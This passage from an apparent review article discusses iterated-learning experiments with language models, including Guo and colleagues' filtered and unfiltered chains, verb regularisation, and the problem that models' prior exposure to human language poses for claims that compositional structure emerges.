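| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 36% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 39% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 35% | 44% |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 28% | 43% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 21% | 41% |

Keeping a random 70% of the passages made no difference; the score at generation 10 was 0.33. The benefit therefore came from which passages were kept, not from having fewer of them. Results for Mistral-7B were nearly the same, with a peak score of 0.48 and a final score of 0.47 under the quality filter.

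The changes in verbs matched the earlier simulations of common and rare words. Without a filter, the share of regular forms in a set of English verbs rose steadily from 0.62 to 0.87. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. German and Turkish also became more regular. Word endings thus became more regular over the same generations in which the text's compositionality score fell.

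Guo and colleagues argue that this rise and fall is characteristic of iterated learning, because learning alone first makes a language more systematic and then degrades it. Other accounts of model collapse predict only decline. To check that the early rise wasn't just the removal of noise from human text, they also started chains from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The score there rose from 0.52 to 0.54 by generation 3, then fell to 0.33.

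A rise of 0.02 is weak evidence for that conclusion. The five unfiltered runs ended between 0.29 and 0.33, so runs of the same chain can differ by more than 0.02. The theory also doesn't obviously predict the fall. In the 2008 chains without a filter, the structure score went up while vocabularies shrank to a few words.

Part of the fall may come from the measure, since a correlation tends to weaken when both variables vary less. The variety of meanings and sentence structures in the text dropped by about half between the third and tenth generations. The drop in correct formulas is harder to explain this way, though a model trained on poor text may be worse at following examples in a prompt.

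The quality filter, which is meant to represent communication, works more like the ambiguity filter of 2008, since a program deletes data between generations and no speaker has to make itself understood. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their grader is not a dialogue partner. The grader also learned from human text, so its grades reintroduce human standards at every step. Replacing it with Flan-T5-XL, from a different family of models, gave almost the same score (0.47), but that model learned from human text too.

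Models with seven billion parameters are small by current standards, and Guo and colleagues say that the findings still need checking in larger ones.

### What the models already know

Earlier training makes these results hard to interpret because, as Griffiths and Kalish proved, chains of samplers converge to their prior. In 2024, Yi Ren and others extended this result to language models that learn from examples in a prompt, assuming that such learning approximates Bayes' rule. A language model's prior includes whatever it absorbed from human text. A chain of such models that arrives at a compositional language may therefore have reached the kind of language the models already knew, so it cannot show that compositionality arose from nothing.

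Guo and colleagues' chains started at 0.41 and 0.52 and ended at 0.31 and 0.33, so the starting text seems to have hardly mattered, as the proof would suggest. English was also present from the beginning, so these chains can show how structure lasts or decays but not how it first appears.

Even the task descriptions contain human language. The prompts of Talebirad and colleagues give the objects names such as *red_circle_small* and *blue_square_large*. These names already have separate parts for colour, shape and size, so a model could produce a perfect compositional code by abbreviating them.

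The 2008 experiment had the same problem, since its participants all spoke English. But there must have been a time when people had no language to copy. Language models are never in that position, because the training that gives them the ability to learn from a prompt also teaches them human languages.

Prior exposure to human languages could easily explain why a model's language becomes regular. It does not easily explain why words merge, since human languages do not use one word for half of all meanings. The signals shared between meanings in the Llama 3 chains and the GPT-5.4-mini games are therefore stronger evidence than the regular structure. They suggest that knowing languages with distinct, reusable words does not stop a model from adopting ambiguous ones when the task allows it.

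The recurrent networks of Galke and colleagues avoid the problem because they had no earlier exposure to human language, although people created the ten languages they learned. Their bias towards regular languages is the clearest result in this group of studies. Galke and colleagues did not put the networks in a chain, but they plan to test how structure arises when such networks communicate with one another.
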